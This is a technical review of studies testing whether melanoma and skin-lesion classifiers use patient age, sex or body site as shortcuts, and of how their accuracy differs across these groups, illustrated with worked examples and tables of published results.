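Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether classifiers pick up demographic variables from several kinds of medical image. For skin, they trained classifiers on ISIC images to recognise cases with no disease finding. They then froze the rest of the network and trained a new last layer to predict the patient's age group or sex from the features the classifier had already learned. Those features contained significant information about both. Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues also attached age and sex predictors to a melanoma classifier, but they did so during training, to weaken the classifier's dependence on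 age and sex.

*Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification* (2018) identified a part of a skin-lesion network that responded strongly to hair-like structures, and other parts that responded to rulers, gel and reflections. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models* (2020), a lesion classifier grouped hairy images together. The 2018 paper cautions that such responses do not establish a causal link to the network's output, and the same is true of responses to age and sex.

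Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, demonstrated the difference with chest X-rays. They trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs on two versions of a dataset. In one version, patients with fluid were on average 11 years older than patients without it, while in the other the two groups had similar ages. They then compared classifiers from the two versions whose features predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years.

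The performance of the classifiers trained on the balanced version changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age, compared with 47% for those trained on the other version. Both groups of classifiers held about the same amount of information about age despite this difference.

Yang and colleagues found that, among their chest X-ray classifiers for the "no finding" task, those with more information about age also had larger differences in error rates between age groups, with a correlation of 0.82. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' apparently opposite result, because Yang and colleagues compared classifiers trained on the same data, while Brown and colleagues compared different training sets. The amount of age information may help rank similar classifiers, but it is not enough to determine whether a given melanoma classifier uses age.

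### Reversing the link between sex and melanoma

The researchers who trained the sex classifier also examined whether networks use sex when classifying lesions. They trained networks to separate melanoma from benign look-alikes, such as nevi and seborrheic keratoses, on images selected so that sex was associated with melanoma. They then tested the networks on images from other clinics, selected so that the association was reversed. A network that had learned to treat signs of one sex as evidence of melanoma would do worse on the reversed test.

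In a moderate version, the odds of melanoma for women were half those for men in the training images and twice those for men in the test images. The AUC on the external images was about 6% lower than that of networks trained and tested without any association. With extreme associations it fell much further, in some cases below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. On held-out images from the training clinics, performance stayed high and rose as the association grew stronger.

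In the most extreme case, every melanoma in the training set comes from one sex and every benign lesion from the other, so a classifier can reduce its training loss as much by recognising the patient's sex as by recognising melanoma.

A rough calculation gives the expected loss in the moderate case. Suppose a classifier has access to each patient's sex and gives it exactly the weight that the training data justify. Suppose also that the test set has equal numbers of men and women and of melanomas and benign lesions, and that the lesion-based scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the lesion alone gives an AUC of 0.80, reversing the association lowers the classifier's AUC to 0.77, a loss of about 4%. If the lesion alone gives 0.70, the AUC falls to 0.64, a loss of about 8%. The measured loss is about what we would expect if the classifier makes substantial use of sex.

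This is good evidence that a melanoma classifier will use signs of sex if sex is associated with the diagnosis in the training data. It is weaker evidence about classifiers trained on the archive as it stands, because the researchers created the associations. The association does reverse between the archive's own sources, but the odds ratios of the two sources that differ most are only a factor of 2.5 apart, compared with a fourfold change between training and test in the moderate experiment. The change would normally be smaller for a classifier trained on a mixture of sources.

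The experiment does not show which sign of sex the melanoma networks used. Hair is the obvious candidate, but the researchers measured its contribution only for the network that predicted sex. Selecting images by sex and diagnosis also links melanoma to anything else that differs between the sexes, including body site.

### Comparing lesions with the same diagnosis

A more direct approach is to test whether a trained classifier's scores are related to the patient's age. A simple correlation would be misleading because melanoma patients are older on average. Any classifier that recognises melanoma will therefore give older patients higher scores, even if it detects only signs of cancer.

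Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, got around this in 2021 by fixing the diagnosis. They asked whether age still predicts the classifier's score among melanomas alone, and among benign lesions alone. In the simplest of their three tests, the steps are as follows:

1. Run the classifier on a set of images with known ages and diagnoses.
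2. Subtract from each score the average score for that diagnosis, and from each age the average age for that diagnosis.
3. Calculate R², the share of the remaining variation in the scores that a straight-line relation with age can explain.
4. Shuffle the values at random, calculate R² again, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real R² is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the score depends on age.

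The invented scores below come from two classifiers, A and B, applied to the same eight lesions.

| Lesion | Age | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 40 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Melanoma | 50 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Melanoma | 70 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Melanoma | 80 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Nevus | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nevus | 30 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Nevus | 50 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Nevus | 60 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both classifiers give every melanoma a higher score than every nevus, so both have an AUC of 1. If we ignore the diagnosis, age explains 25% of the variation in A's scores, only because the melanoma patients are older.

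The average age is 60 for the melanomas and 40 for the nevi, and both classifiers have an average score of 0.7 for melanomas and 0.2 for nevi. After each group's averages are subtracted, the four melanoma ages become −20, −10, 10 and 20. A's scores for them become −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, and B's become −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Over all eight lesions, R² is now 0 for A and 0.82 for B. Among lesions with the same diagnosis, only B's score rises with age.

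The subtraction test finds only straight-line relations, so Reimers and colleagues added two other tests. One checks whether a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no splits, can predict one variable from the other. The second is a more general measure of dependence that can detect curved relations, but it needs so much computation that they ran it on 1,000 randomly chosen images. They counted a classifier as using a variable if at least two of the three tests found a dependence.

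### What the tests found for age and sex

Reimers and colleagues tested 23 outputs from classifiers that followed two successful designs. Classifiers of the first design, trained on the 2017 challenge data, produced nine melanoma outputs and six seborrheic keratosis outputs. The second design was a reduced version of the system that won the 2019 challenge, with one output for each of its eight diagnoses. They used the images and records of HAM10000 to test for age and sex, and the first 10,000 images in the archive to test for coloured patches. More than 9,000 of those 10,000 images come from the study of children's moles.

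| Outputs tested | Depend on age | Depend on sex | Depend on coloured patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2017 data | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seborrheic keratosis, 2017 data | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Eight diagnoses, 2019 design | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 20 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 22 of 23 |

The contrast between age and sex fits the training data, where learning signs of age helps a network more than learning signs of sex. The classifiers may still be able to detect sex, since another network could predict it with an AUC of 0.78.

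The melanoma output of the 2019 design is an exception to the result for age. Only one of the three tests found a dependence on age, possibly because HAM10000 was part of the system's training data. A classifier's scores for its training images are often very close to their labels, which leaves little variation for age to explain. The tests may therefore have missed a dependence that would appear on new images.

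To check for false alarms, Reimers and colleagues also tested four features that should be irrelevant, such as a lesion's orientation in the photograph. Only two of the 92 combinations of output and feature showed a dependence under the majority rule, and both involved the 2019 design and the image's position in the archive. Position may be relevant after all, because images from the same source have consecutive numbers and the sources of HAM10000 differ greatly in their share of melanomas. The two apparent false alarms could therefore be a sign that the system distinguishes between sources.

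The count of 20 out of 23 overstates the independent evidence. The nine melanoma outputs from the 2017 data come from only three types of network, combined with different ways of pooling predictions for altered copies of an image. The eight outputs of the 2019 design all come from one system.

The three tests also often gave different results. The decision-tree test found a dependence on age for only four outputs, so nearly every majority for age came from the other two tests. For sex, the test for curved relations was positive for 12 outputs, but another test was also positive for only four of them. A different rule for combining the tests would have given quite different totals.

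A positive result also does not mean that the effect is large. With about 10,000 images, a classifier can pass the subtraction test when age explains only 0.07% of the variation in scores that remains after fixing the diagnosis (R² = 0.0007). The published counts do not distinguish such a classifier from one like B in the example.

### Age itself or something that comes with it

Reimers and colleagues conclude that a classifier uses age if its score depends on age when the diagnosis is held fixed. They reason that only the classifier can then connect age and the score. This holds only if age is independent of everything else in the image that the classifier might use. They acknowledge that real features overlap, and that a researcher has to decide what information each feature includes.

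For age and melanoma, the assumption is doubtful, because melanomas in older patients may differ in thickness or subtype from those in younger patients. Suppose a classifier responds only to thickness, giving thin melanomas a score of 0.6 and thick ones 0.9. If 80% of melanomas in older patients are thick, compared with 40% in younger patients, the average scores are 0.84 and 0.72. The test would show that the score depends on age, although the classifier has responded only to a real property of the cancer.

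Benign lesions raise the same problem, especially when the label is binary. The "not melanoma" class then includes both nevi, which are common in young patients, and seborrheic keratoses, which are typical of older skin. If a classifier separates keratoses from melanoma less well than it separates nevi from melanoma, it will give keratoses higher scores, and the scores of benign lesions will rise with age. Using the full list of diagnoses removes only some of this effect, because nevi also change in appearance with age.

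A stricter test would hold more than the diagnosis constant, by comparing melanomas of the same subtype and similar thickness, or only nevi with the same dermoscopic pattern. If the score still varied with age, the classifier would be more likely to be using a shortcut. This test needs detailed pathology records. It also needs many more images, because each extra condition divides the data into smaller groups and the 2020 training set has only 584 melanomas.

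Reimers and colleagues point out that the test can also miss a real effect, because it cannot detect an influence that changes individual scores but leaves their overall distribution the same. Suppose a classifier raises the scores of half the older patients and lowers those of the other half by the same amount, and does the same for younger patients but in response to different signs. Age would affect individual scores, but both age groups would have the same distribution of scores.

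For most of the tested outputs, the scores therefore vary with age in a way that the diagnosis does not account for. This result does not establish how much of the variation comes from wrinkles, sun damage or hair, and how much from differences between the lesions themselves. The result for coloured patches is easier to interpret, because a patch is not part of the disease.

### Changing how much the classifier knows about age

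Researchers can train many versions of a classifier that encode different amounts of information about age and see how their behaviour changes. Brown and colleagues call this shortcut testing. They define shortcut learning as an effect of the encoded variable that makes a classifier less fair without considerably improving its performance. Under this definition, a classifier can use age without shortcut learning.

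They add a second output to the network, which predicts age from the same features as the diagnosis. During training, they vary how strongly this output affects the features. A positive setting encourages the network to store information about age, and a negative setting encourages it to remove that information. They train five classifiers at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125. For each classifier, they measure how well its features predict age and how much its error rates change with the patient's age. They conclude that shortcut learning is present if classifiers with more information about age also tend to have more unequal error rates across ages.

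The method worked as intended on chest X-rays when the researchers changed the age gap between patients with and without fluid around the lungs. Widening the gap raised the correlation between age information and unequal errors from 0.22 to 0.67 in absolute value. After they removed the gap, the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

They also tested acne detection in a dermatology model that distinguishes many skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model's features predicted age with an average error of 9.6 years, compared with 7.3 years for a network trained to predict age and 13.3 years for always guessing the average age. The model was also considerably worse at detecting acne in older patients, so all the usual warning signs of a shortcut based on age were present.

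Yet changing the amount of information about age made no clear difference to the inequality (absolute correlation 0.18, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including a different appearance of acne in older patients, too few examples of it, and less reliable labels. The result does not rule out a weak shortcut, and the method does not measure a shortcut's strength. Still, the case is a reason not to treat unequal accuracy, or information about age inside the network, as proof of a shortcut.

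This result is for acne, so it does not settle whether melanoma classifiers use age as a shortcut. Shortcut testing would also have some of the same difficulty as the test that holds the diagnosis fixed. Brown and colleagues treated a disease as either present or absent, and they note that its severity or subtype may also be correlated with age, which could produce other kinds of shortcut.

### Changing the image

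The most convincing way to test whether a classifier uses a variable is to change only that variable in the image and see whether the score changes. Researchers did this with surgical ink by photographing the same lesions before and after marking the skin. The markings raised a commercial classifier's melanoma scores and, according to *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, lowered its specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%.

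Such an experiment is impossible for age, because nobody can photograph the same lesion on a person 30 years younger. Part of the effect of sex would be easier to test, because a clinic could photograph a lesion, shave the surrounding skin and photograph it again. This would measure the effect of hair, the strongest known sign of sex in these images, without artificial images.

Researchers can study variables that nobody can change in the clinic by generating counterfactual images, which are versions of an image altered to change the classifier's output. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, contrasts them with saliency maps, which highlight the regions that contributed most to a prediction. A saliency map can highlight a coloured patch but is less useful for age, which has no single location in the image.

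DeGrave and colleagues used counterfactual images and dermatologists' judgement to examine five dermatology classifiers. The classifiers responded to pigmentation patterns in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Skin texture changes with age and sun exposure, so age could affect a score through it. But texture also varies with body site, so a response to texture does not show that age is the cause.

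Generated images bring their own errors, and *Testing concept-level audits* measured some of them. It built an image generator with separate controls for seven features that dermatologists look for in a lesion, but the controls did not act independently. On realistic images, turning up the control for irregular pigmentation increased blue-whitish veil more than twice as much as it increased irregular pigmentation, in units of each feature's normal variation.

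They then applied the method to classifiers for which they knew the correct answer. In 16 of these, each classifier had learned to detect one chosen feature from training images carefully matched on the other features, and the method identified the right feature every time. An earlier, less careful design had failed. They also tested 18 classifiers trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, which could not have learned anything useful about melanoma but still gave statistically significant responses to some controls. Real melanoma classifiers' response to pigmentation was about four times as large in comparable units, so the researchers consider it genuine.

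None of the seven features was age, sex or body site. A control for "older skin" would probably be even harder to isolate, because it could add sun damage, remove hair and change the lesion at the same time. To interpret a melanoma classifier's response, researchers would need at least two comparisons. A classifier known to detect age would show whether the control works, and classifiers trained on shuffled labels would show how large a response can arise by chance.

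### Body site

None of these experiments tested whether a melanoma classifier uses body site. Reimers and colleagues could have included it, because HAM10000 records the site of most lesions, but their list of variables contained only age, sex, skin colour and coloured patches.

Some indirect evidence that classifiers use these variables comes from an experiment cited by Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues. Another group gradually removed the surrounding skin from the images given to a classifier of seven types of skin lesion, and the more skin they removed, the worse it performed. The surrounding skin shows the body site, especially on palms and soles, but it also contains signs of age, sex and the clinic's equipment. Performance could have dropped because the classifier lost any of these cues, or because the altered images looked unlike those used in training.

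Holding the diagnosis constant would be less informative for site than for age, because the signs of early melanoma depend on site. On the trunk and limbs, common signs include an irregular network of brown or black lines. On the face, the network takes a different form because of the structure of facial skin. On palms and soles, the pigment often follows the ridges of the skin. Even a classifier that relied only on the correct signs at each site could give different average scores to melanomas from different sites because some signs are easier to recognise, and the test would count this difference as use of body site.

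A better experiment would keep the lesion unchanged and replace only the surrounding skin, for example by putting facial skin around a mole from the back. If the melanoma score rose, the classifier would be responding to the surroundings. If it did not, the classifier could still be using site, because the network that predicted body site got much of its information about the face and trunk from the lesion itself.

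## Accuracy by sex, age group and body site

A stratified evaluation measures a classifier's performance separately within each sex, age group or body site. It requires only the classifier's scores and the metadata of the test images, which are all that most researchers testing a classifier have. Results for sex disagree, as one experiment on the 2017 ISIC challenge data found a large gap, while larger tests found small gaps in both directions. The evidence on age and site is more consistent. In two clinical studies, the winner of the 2020 challenge wrongly flagged more lesions in older patients, and a marketed classifier did little better than chance on nails.

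### How a pooled score can mislead

Suppose a test set contains one lesion from each of 1,000 young patients, 20 of whom have a melanoma, and 1,000 old patients, 180 of whom have a melanoma. A program ignores the image and scores every young patient 0.02 and every old patient 0.18. Within each age group, every melanoma ties with every benign lesion, so the AUC is 0.5.

Pooling the two groups gives 200 melanomas and 1,800 benign lesions, or 360,000 pairs, with ties again counted as half.

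| Melanoma from | Benign lesion from | Pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old patient | Young patient | 180 × 980 = 176,400 | 176,400 |
| Old patient | Old patient | 180 × 820 = 147,600 | 73,800 |
| Young patient | Young patient | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | 9,800 |
| Young patient | Old patient | 20 × 820 = 16,400 | 0 |
| All | All | 360,000 | 260,000 |

The pooled AUC is 260,000/360,000, or 0.72, although the program cannot help a doctor decide which of two old patients has the melanoma. The AUC exceeds 0.5 only because it includes comparisons between patients of different ages.

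Real classifiers may gain much less this way. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) tested ADAE ("All Data Are Ext"), the winner of the 2020 challenge, on suspicious lesions from German university hospitals. ADAE averages the outputs of 18 types of network, four of which receive the patient's age, sex and lesion site along with the image.

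| Age | Melanomas | Other lesions | Pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 14 | 163 | 2,282 | 0.974 |
| 35–54 | 109 | 263 | 28,667 | 0.931 |
| 55–74 | 287 | 284 | 81,508 | 0.913 |
| Over 74 | 243 | 208 | 50,544 | 0.879 |

Weighted by number of pairs, the AUCs within age groups average 0.906. The pooled AUC was 0.916, so comparisons between age groups added only about 0.01. A score based on these four age groups alone would have an AUC of 0.66. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues measured a similar AUC of 0.649 for age alone among lesions that New York dermatologists had chosen to biopsy (*Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, 2023).

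### Equal AUC with unequal errors

Calculating the AUC separately for each group does not reveal every difference between groups, because each AUC depends only on the order of the scores within that group. In practice, doctors would use one threshold for everyone. In the invented example below, every score in the older group is 0.2 higher than the corresponding score in the younger group.

| Group | Melanoma scores | Benign scores | AUC | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Specificity at 0.5 |
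|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.94 | 50% | 100% |
| Older | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.94 | 100% | 75% |

The classifier ranks lesions equally well in both groups, but it misses half the melanomas in younger patients and none in older ones. A classifier that gave higher melanoma scores to images with signs of age could produce this pattern. Adding the same amount to every older patient's score doesn't change the order within the group, so calculating the AUC separately for each age group cannot reveal this effect.

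Marchetti and colleagues tested ADAE at a threshold meant to catch 95% of melanomas and found that specificity differed between body sites much more than AUC did. The AUC was 0.863 for lesions on the head and neck and 0.858 for those on the torso, while specificity was 17% and 45%. Following the classifier would have spared patients about 8 of 46 unnecessary melanoma biopsies on the head and neck, compared with about 114 of 253 on the torso. Sensitivity was similar, at 95% on the head and neck and 97% on the torso, but these estimates are based on only 20 and 35 melanomas.

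The AUC also does not measure calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the lesions to which it assigns a 10% probability of melanoma are melanomas. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, tested the top three classifiers from the 2020 challenge on its 10,982 test images. None had a significantly different AUC for women and men, either under or over 50.

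They then checked ADAE's calibration by training small auxiliary models to predict, from the metadata and ADAE's own output and internal features, where its probabilities would be wrong. ADAE did make the predicted errors on images held out from this training. To see which variables mattered, they shuffled each one and measured how much the evidence of miscalibration weakened. Apart from ADAE's own score, age mattered most.

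ADAE's errors with age may still be small, because the test counted any deviation from perfect calibration as a failure. ADAE would also be expected to overestimate risk somewhat at every age, because melanomas made up 8.7% of the lesions in its training data but only 2.4% of the test images, and because the challenge ranked teams by AUC, which does not reward correct probabilities. The importance ranking of age is more informative than the overestimation itself, but it does not give the size of the error in each age group.

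### A large gap between men and women

Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier on the 2017 challenge data to see whether it performed equally well for both sexes and for younger and older patients. They kept only images with a recorded age and sex, which left 1,744 for training, 149 for validation and 553 for testing. The training images were almost evenly divided between men (886) and women (858), but more came from patients under 60 (1,087) than from patients aged 60 or over (657).

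The classifier was an Inception-v4, a common type of image network, pretrained to recognise objects in everyday photographs. For each test image, the researchers averaged its scores over 32 randomly altered copies. The AUC was 0.83 overall, 0.90 for women and 0.76 for men. It was 0.76 for patients under 60 and 0.84 for those aged 60 and over.

The gap between the sexes recurred across training runs. It was 0.12 to 0.15 in three control runs, in which the researchers added a second output to the network without letting it affect the features. All the runs used the same test images, however, so the gap could still partly reflect which lesions were in that set.

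Although the training data were divided evenly between men and women, one sex could still have a higher proportion of melanomas or harder lesions. Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues found the gap surprising and suggested that age and sex may affect how difficult a lesion is to diagnose.

### Training the network against age and sex

They then tried to close the gaps with adversarial training. The network has a shared part, the encoder, which turns an image into features. One output uses these features to classify the lesion, and another uses them to predict the patient's age or sex. Training repeats three steps:

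1. **Learn the diagnosis.** Update the encoder and the melanoma output to reduce errors in the diagnosis.
2. **Learn the patient variable.** Freeze the encoder and update only the second output, so that it predicts age or sex as well as possible from the current features.
3. **Remove the patient variable.** Freeze the second output and update the encoder to make that output's predictions worse.

For most of the experiments, the researchers measured success in step 2 by the squared correlation between the predicted and true values. The penalty on the encoder in step 3 is

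penalty = λ × correlation²

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. With λ = 5, a correlation of 0.6 costs the encoder 1.8, while a correlation of 0.1 costs only 0.05. The encoder can lower the penalty by discarding the features from which the second output predicts the variable. If λ is 0, the second output only measures how much information the features contain.

Steps 2 and 3 used only images without melanoma. If melanoma images had been included, any feature that detected cancer would also have helped predict age, and the penalty would have pushed the encoder to discard it.

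| Training | Overall AUC | Under 60 | 60 and over | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Against age, λ = 5 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Against sex, λ = 5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Against sex, other penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Training against age reduced the AUC gap between the age groups from 0.08 to 0.03, mostly by lowering the AUC for older patients. It also widened the gap between the sexes. Training against sex narrowed that gap from 0.14 to 0.05, but the AUC fell by 0.12 for women and by 0.03 for men. The overall AUC dropped to 0.72, and to 0.64 for patients under 60. Using the standard penalty for a two-way classification instead of the correlation changed almost nothing (last row).

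Removing signs of sex did not improve the classifier's poor results for men, as it should have if reliance on those signs had caused them. The gap may instead have narrowed because the adversarial runs stopped much earlier than the ordinary ones, leaving the classifier less well trained. Stopping an ordinary run once its AUC reached 0.72 and measuring the gap then would have been a useful control. In later experiments by Raumanns and colleagues, the results of adversarial training also varied more between training runs than those of the two methods they compared it with.

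The control runs give another reason to doubt that a sex shortcut explains the gap. The features predicted age better than they predicted sex, yet the gap between the sexes was larger than the gap between the age groups. Reimers and colleagues' tests of other classifiers trained on the 2017 data also support this doubt, since all nine melanoma outputs depended on age but only three depended on sex.

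### Other tests by sex

In *Does sex matter?*, Kommoss, Winkler and colleagues (2022) tested Moleanalyzer Pro, a classifier approved for sale in Europe, on 773 images from women and 776 from men. They found no significant difference in AUC between the sexes, although in most of the open image collections they examined, about 60% of the images came from men.

The table compares these results with those for ADAE and for the classifier trained by Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues.

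| Study | Classifier | Test images or lesions | AUC, women | AUC, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues | Inception-v4, ordinary training | 553 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Kommoss and colleagues | Moleanalyzer Pro | 1,549 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| Dominique and colleagues | ADAE, 2020 challenge images | 10,982 | 0.946 | 0.951 |
| Marchetti and colleagues | ADAE, New York | 603 | 0.806 | 0.877 |
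| Heinlein and colleagues | ADAE, Germany | 1,571 | 0.923 | 0.909 |

ADAE had a higher AUC for men than for women in New York, but a slightly higher AUC for women in Germany. Because the classifier was the same, these differences must come from the patients, the images or chance. Chance could well explain the New York difference, because the women there had only 32 melanomas.

The type of network probably does not explain why Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues found a much larger gap than Kommoss and colleagues. *Skin lesions of face and scalp* (Haenssle, Winkler and colleagues, 2021) reports that Moleanalyzer Pro is also a modified Inception-v4. The difficulty of the test images is a more likely cause. When the AUC is about 0.98 for both sexes, the classifier makes so few ranking errors that a large gap is almost impossible.

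Even in that test, where the AUC was nearly equal for the two sexes, the classifier wrongly flagged 1.3% of women's benign lesions and 3.1% of men's. Sensitivity was 87.0% for women and 87.1% for men. The confidence intervals for the two specificities overlap slightly, so the difference in false alarms may be due to chance.

### Real and artificial melanomas

Stratified evaluation is difficult when groups are small, especially for combinations such as young women with dark skin. Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, tried to fill the gaps with artificial images. They trained an image generator on dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive, each paired with a text description of the patient and lesion. They then requested 850 melanoma images for each of 96 combinations of sex, age and skin type, or 81,600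 in total.

They tested three published classifiers on these images and on real melanomas from MILK10k, a collection in the ISIC archive. The table gives the sensitivity for each sex.

| Classifier | Women, real | Men, real | Women, artificial | Men, artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | 18.1% | 24.3% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| MelaNet | 54.2% | 63.0% | 65.9% | 67.1% |
| SkinLesionDensenet | 53.0% | 37.3% | 52.6% | 42.7% |

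On the same real melanomas, DeepGuide and MelaNet had higher sensitivity for men, while SkinLesionDensenet had much higher sensitivity for women. If melanomas were simply harder to recognise in one sex, all three classifiers should have done worse on that sex. At least some of the differences must therefore depend on the classifier, including where its threshold falls relative to the scores for men and women.

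Age differences were larger for MelaNet. Its sensitivity on real melanomas ranged from 14% in patients of about 30 to 77% in the age group where it did best. Because Watanabe and colleagues tested only melanomas, their results cannot show whether MelaNet recognised melanomas better in older patients or gave all older patients higher scores. Testing it on benign images from the same age groups would distinguish these explanations.

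The artificial images reproduced the direction of all three sex differences, but they were less reliable for age. SkinLesionDensenet's sensitivity was lowest at about age 70 on real images and at about age 30 on artificial ones. The generator produced better images for age groups with more training data, so a classifier could do worse on artificial melanomas from an age group with little training data because the images were worse.

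A small gap in sensitivity can also be misleading when a classifier performs badly overall. DeepGuide had the smallest gap between the sexes on artificial images, at 1.1 percentage points, but it missed about 95% of the melanomas.

### Face, palms, soles and nails

The clearest differences between body sites come from a test of Moleanalyzer Pro. *Melanoma recognition by a deep learning convolutional neural network* (2020) compared six sets of images, each with 30 melanomas and 100 benign lesions of a similar type or location. Every set had the same proportion of melanomas, so differences in that proportion could not affect the comparison. The AUC was above 0.92 on the sets of common spreading melanomas, nodular melanomas and flat melanomas of sun-damaged facial skin. The results for the other three sets follow.

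| Site | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palms and soles | 83.3% | 91.0% | 0.928 |
| Mucosa | 93.3% | 38.0% | 0.754 |
| Under the nails | 53.3% | 68.0% | 0.621 |

The classifier missed 14 of 30 melanomas under the nails and wrongly flagged 32 of 100 benign lesions there. According to the study, more training images of nails and mucosa should improve the results. A lack of such images is a plausible cause, since HAM10000, for example, excludes both sites. If so, the lower accuracy would come from gaps in the training data rather than from a shortcut the classifier learned.

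For palms and soles, the AUC was comparable to that of the easier sets, but the classifier flagged fewer melanomas and fewer other lesions. This would happen if it gave lower scores to all lesions at these sites. It could have learned to do so from the archive, where melanomas are a smaller share of palm and sole lesions than of lesions elsewhere, but the test cannot establish that it did.

In Germany, ADAE made the opposite kind of error on palms and soles, catching 10 of 11 melanomas but wrongly flagging 11 of the 18 other lesions, for an AUC of 0.798. Dermatologists examining the same patients caught 9 of the 11 melanomas and wrongly flagged 4 of the 18 other lesions. The numbers are small, but they give reason not to assume that classifiers trained on archive images all make the same errors at a given site. The German study excluded lesions under the nails, so it does not provide a second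 test of the weakest result.

Facial lesions are hard to diagnose even for specialists, because early melanomas there can resemble sun spots and keratoses. Haenssle and colleagues tested the classifier Moleanalyzer Pro on 100 face and scalp lesions, including many that were difficult to tell apart. Its AUC was 0.929. It correctly classified 88.9% of the nevi but only 56.7% of the sun spots and seborrheic keratoses.

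They also tested it on 240 face and scalp lesions from a practice in Queensland, where the AUC was 0.814 and specificity was 48.4%. They suggest that severe sun damage around the benign lesions caused the low specificity. The melanomas were also unusually early, with all but one confined to the outermost layer of skin, which could help explain the lower AUC. A low score on facial lesions can therefore reflect the site, the surrounding skin and the stage of the cancer.

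In the German study, ADAE's AUC was 0.881 on the head and neck, 0.951 on the front of the torso and 0.920 on the back. Its specificity on the head and neck was 67%, almost the same as its overall specificity. Marchetti and colleagues had found very low specificity on the head and neck, but the German researchers used a different threshold.

### Results for foundation models

Recent dermatology systems are often foundation models adapted to a particular task. A foundation model is a large network that first learns general features from many images, mostly without diagnostic labels. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained PanDerm, the foundation model in *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology*, on more than two million skin images and tested how well it distinguished the seven diagnoses in HAM10000.

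The researchers report results by group as a weighted F1 score. For each diagnosis, F1 combines the share of true cases that the model finds with the share of its positive calls that are correct, and a score of 1 is perfect. They then average these scores, giving common diagnoses more weight.

| Group | Images | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 563 | 0.963 |
| Men | 659 | 0.951 |
| Young | 34 | 0.913 |
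| Middle age group | 669 | 0.984 |
| Old | 517 | 0.923 |
| Face | 70 | 0.862 |
| Back | 256 | 0.919 |
| "Trunk" | 259 | 0.993 |

Weighted F1 differs little between the sexes but is much lower for the face than for most other sites. Scores are hard to compare between sites, however, because weighted F1 depends on the mix of diagnoses. A program that called every lesion a nevus would score 0.93 in a group with 95% nevi and 0.33 in a group with 50%. The difference between face and trunk could therefore come largely from the variety of lesions on the face.

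The difference between "trunk" and "back" is also suspicious, since the back is part of the trunk. Different clinics probably used different labels, in which case some of the apparent effect of site is due to the source of the images. The smallest groups provide little evidence. PanDerm had a perfect score on the scalp and on the genitals, but with only eight images each.

*DermINO* (2025) describes another foundation model and reports stable performance for both sexes on Derm7pt, a separate skin-image dataset. It calls for further analysis by age. Sensitivity and specificity in each group would be more useful for assessing melanoma detection, because a model can have a high average over seven diagnoses and still miss melanomas.

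### Harder lesions or a shortcut

Comparing a classifier with doctors can help explain a gap in accuracy between patient groups. In the German study, both ADAE and the dermatologists wrongly flagged more lesions in older patients.

| Age | ADAE sensitivity | ADAE specificity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 100% | 77.9% | 57.1% | 96.3% |
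| 35–54 | 94.5% | 69.2% | 78.0% | 86.3% |
| 55–74 | 91.3% | 67.3% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Over 74 | 91.8% | 56.7% | 71.6% | 69.7% |

The parallel fall in specificity suggests that non-melanomas are harder to recognise in older patients. This evidence is not conclusive, because the dermatologists knew each patient's age and may have been more suspicious of lesions in older people. *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, says that possible confounders of ADAE's weaker results in older patients need further investigation.

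ADAE caught all 14 melanomas in patients under 35, while the dermatologists caught eight. Training on many benign images from young people could teach a classifier to overlook their melanomas. These results are evidence against a severe loss of sensitivity in ADAE, but 14 cases are too few to exclude a moderate one.

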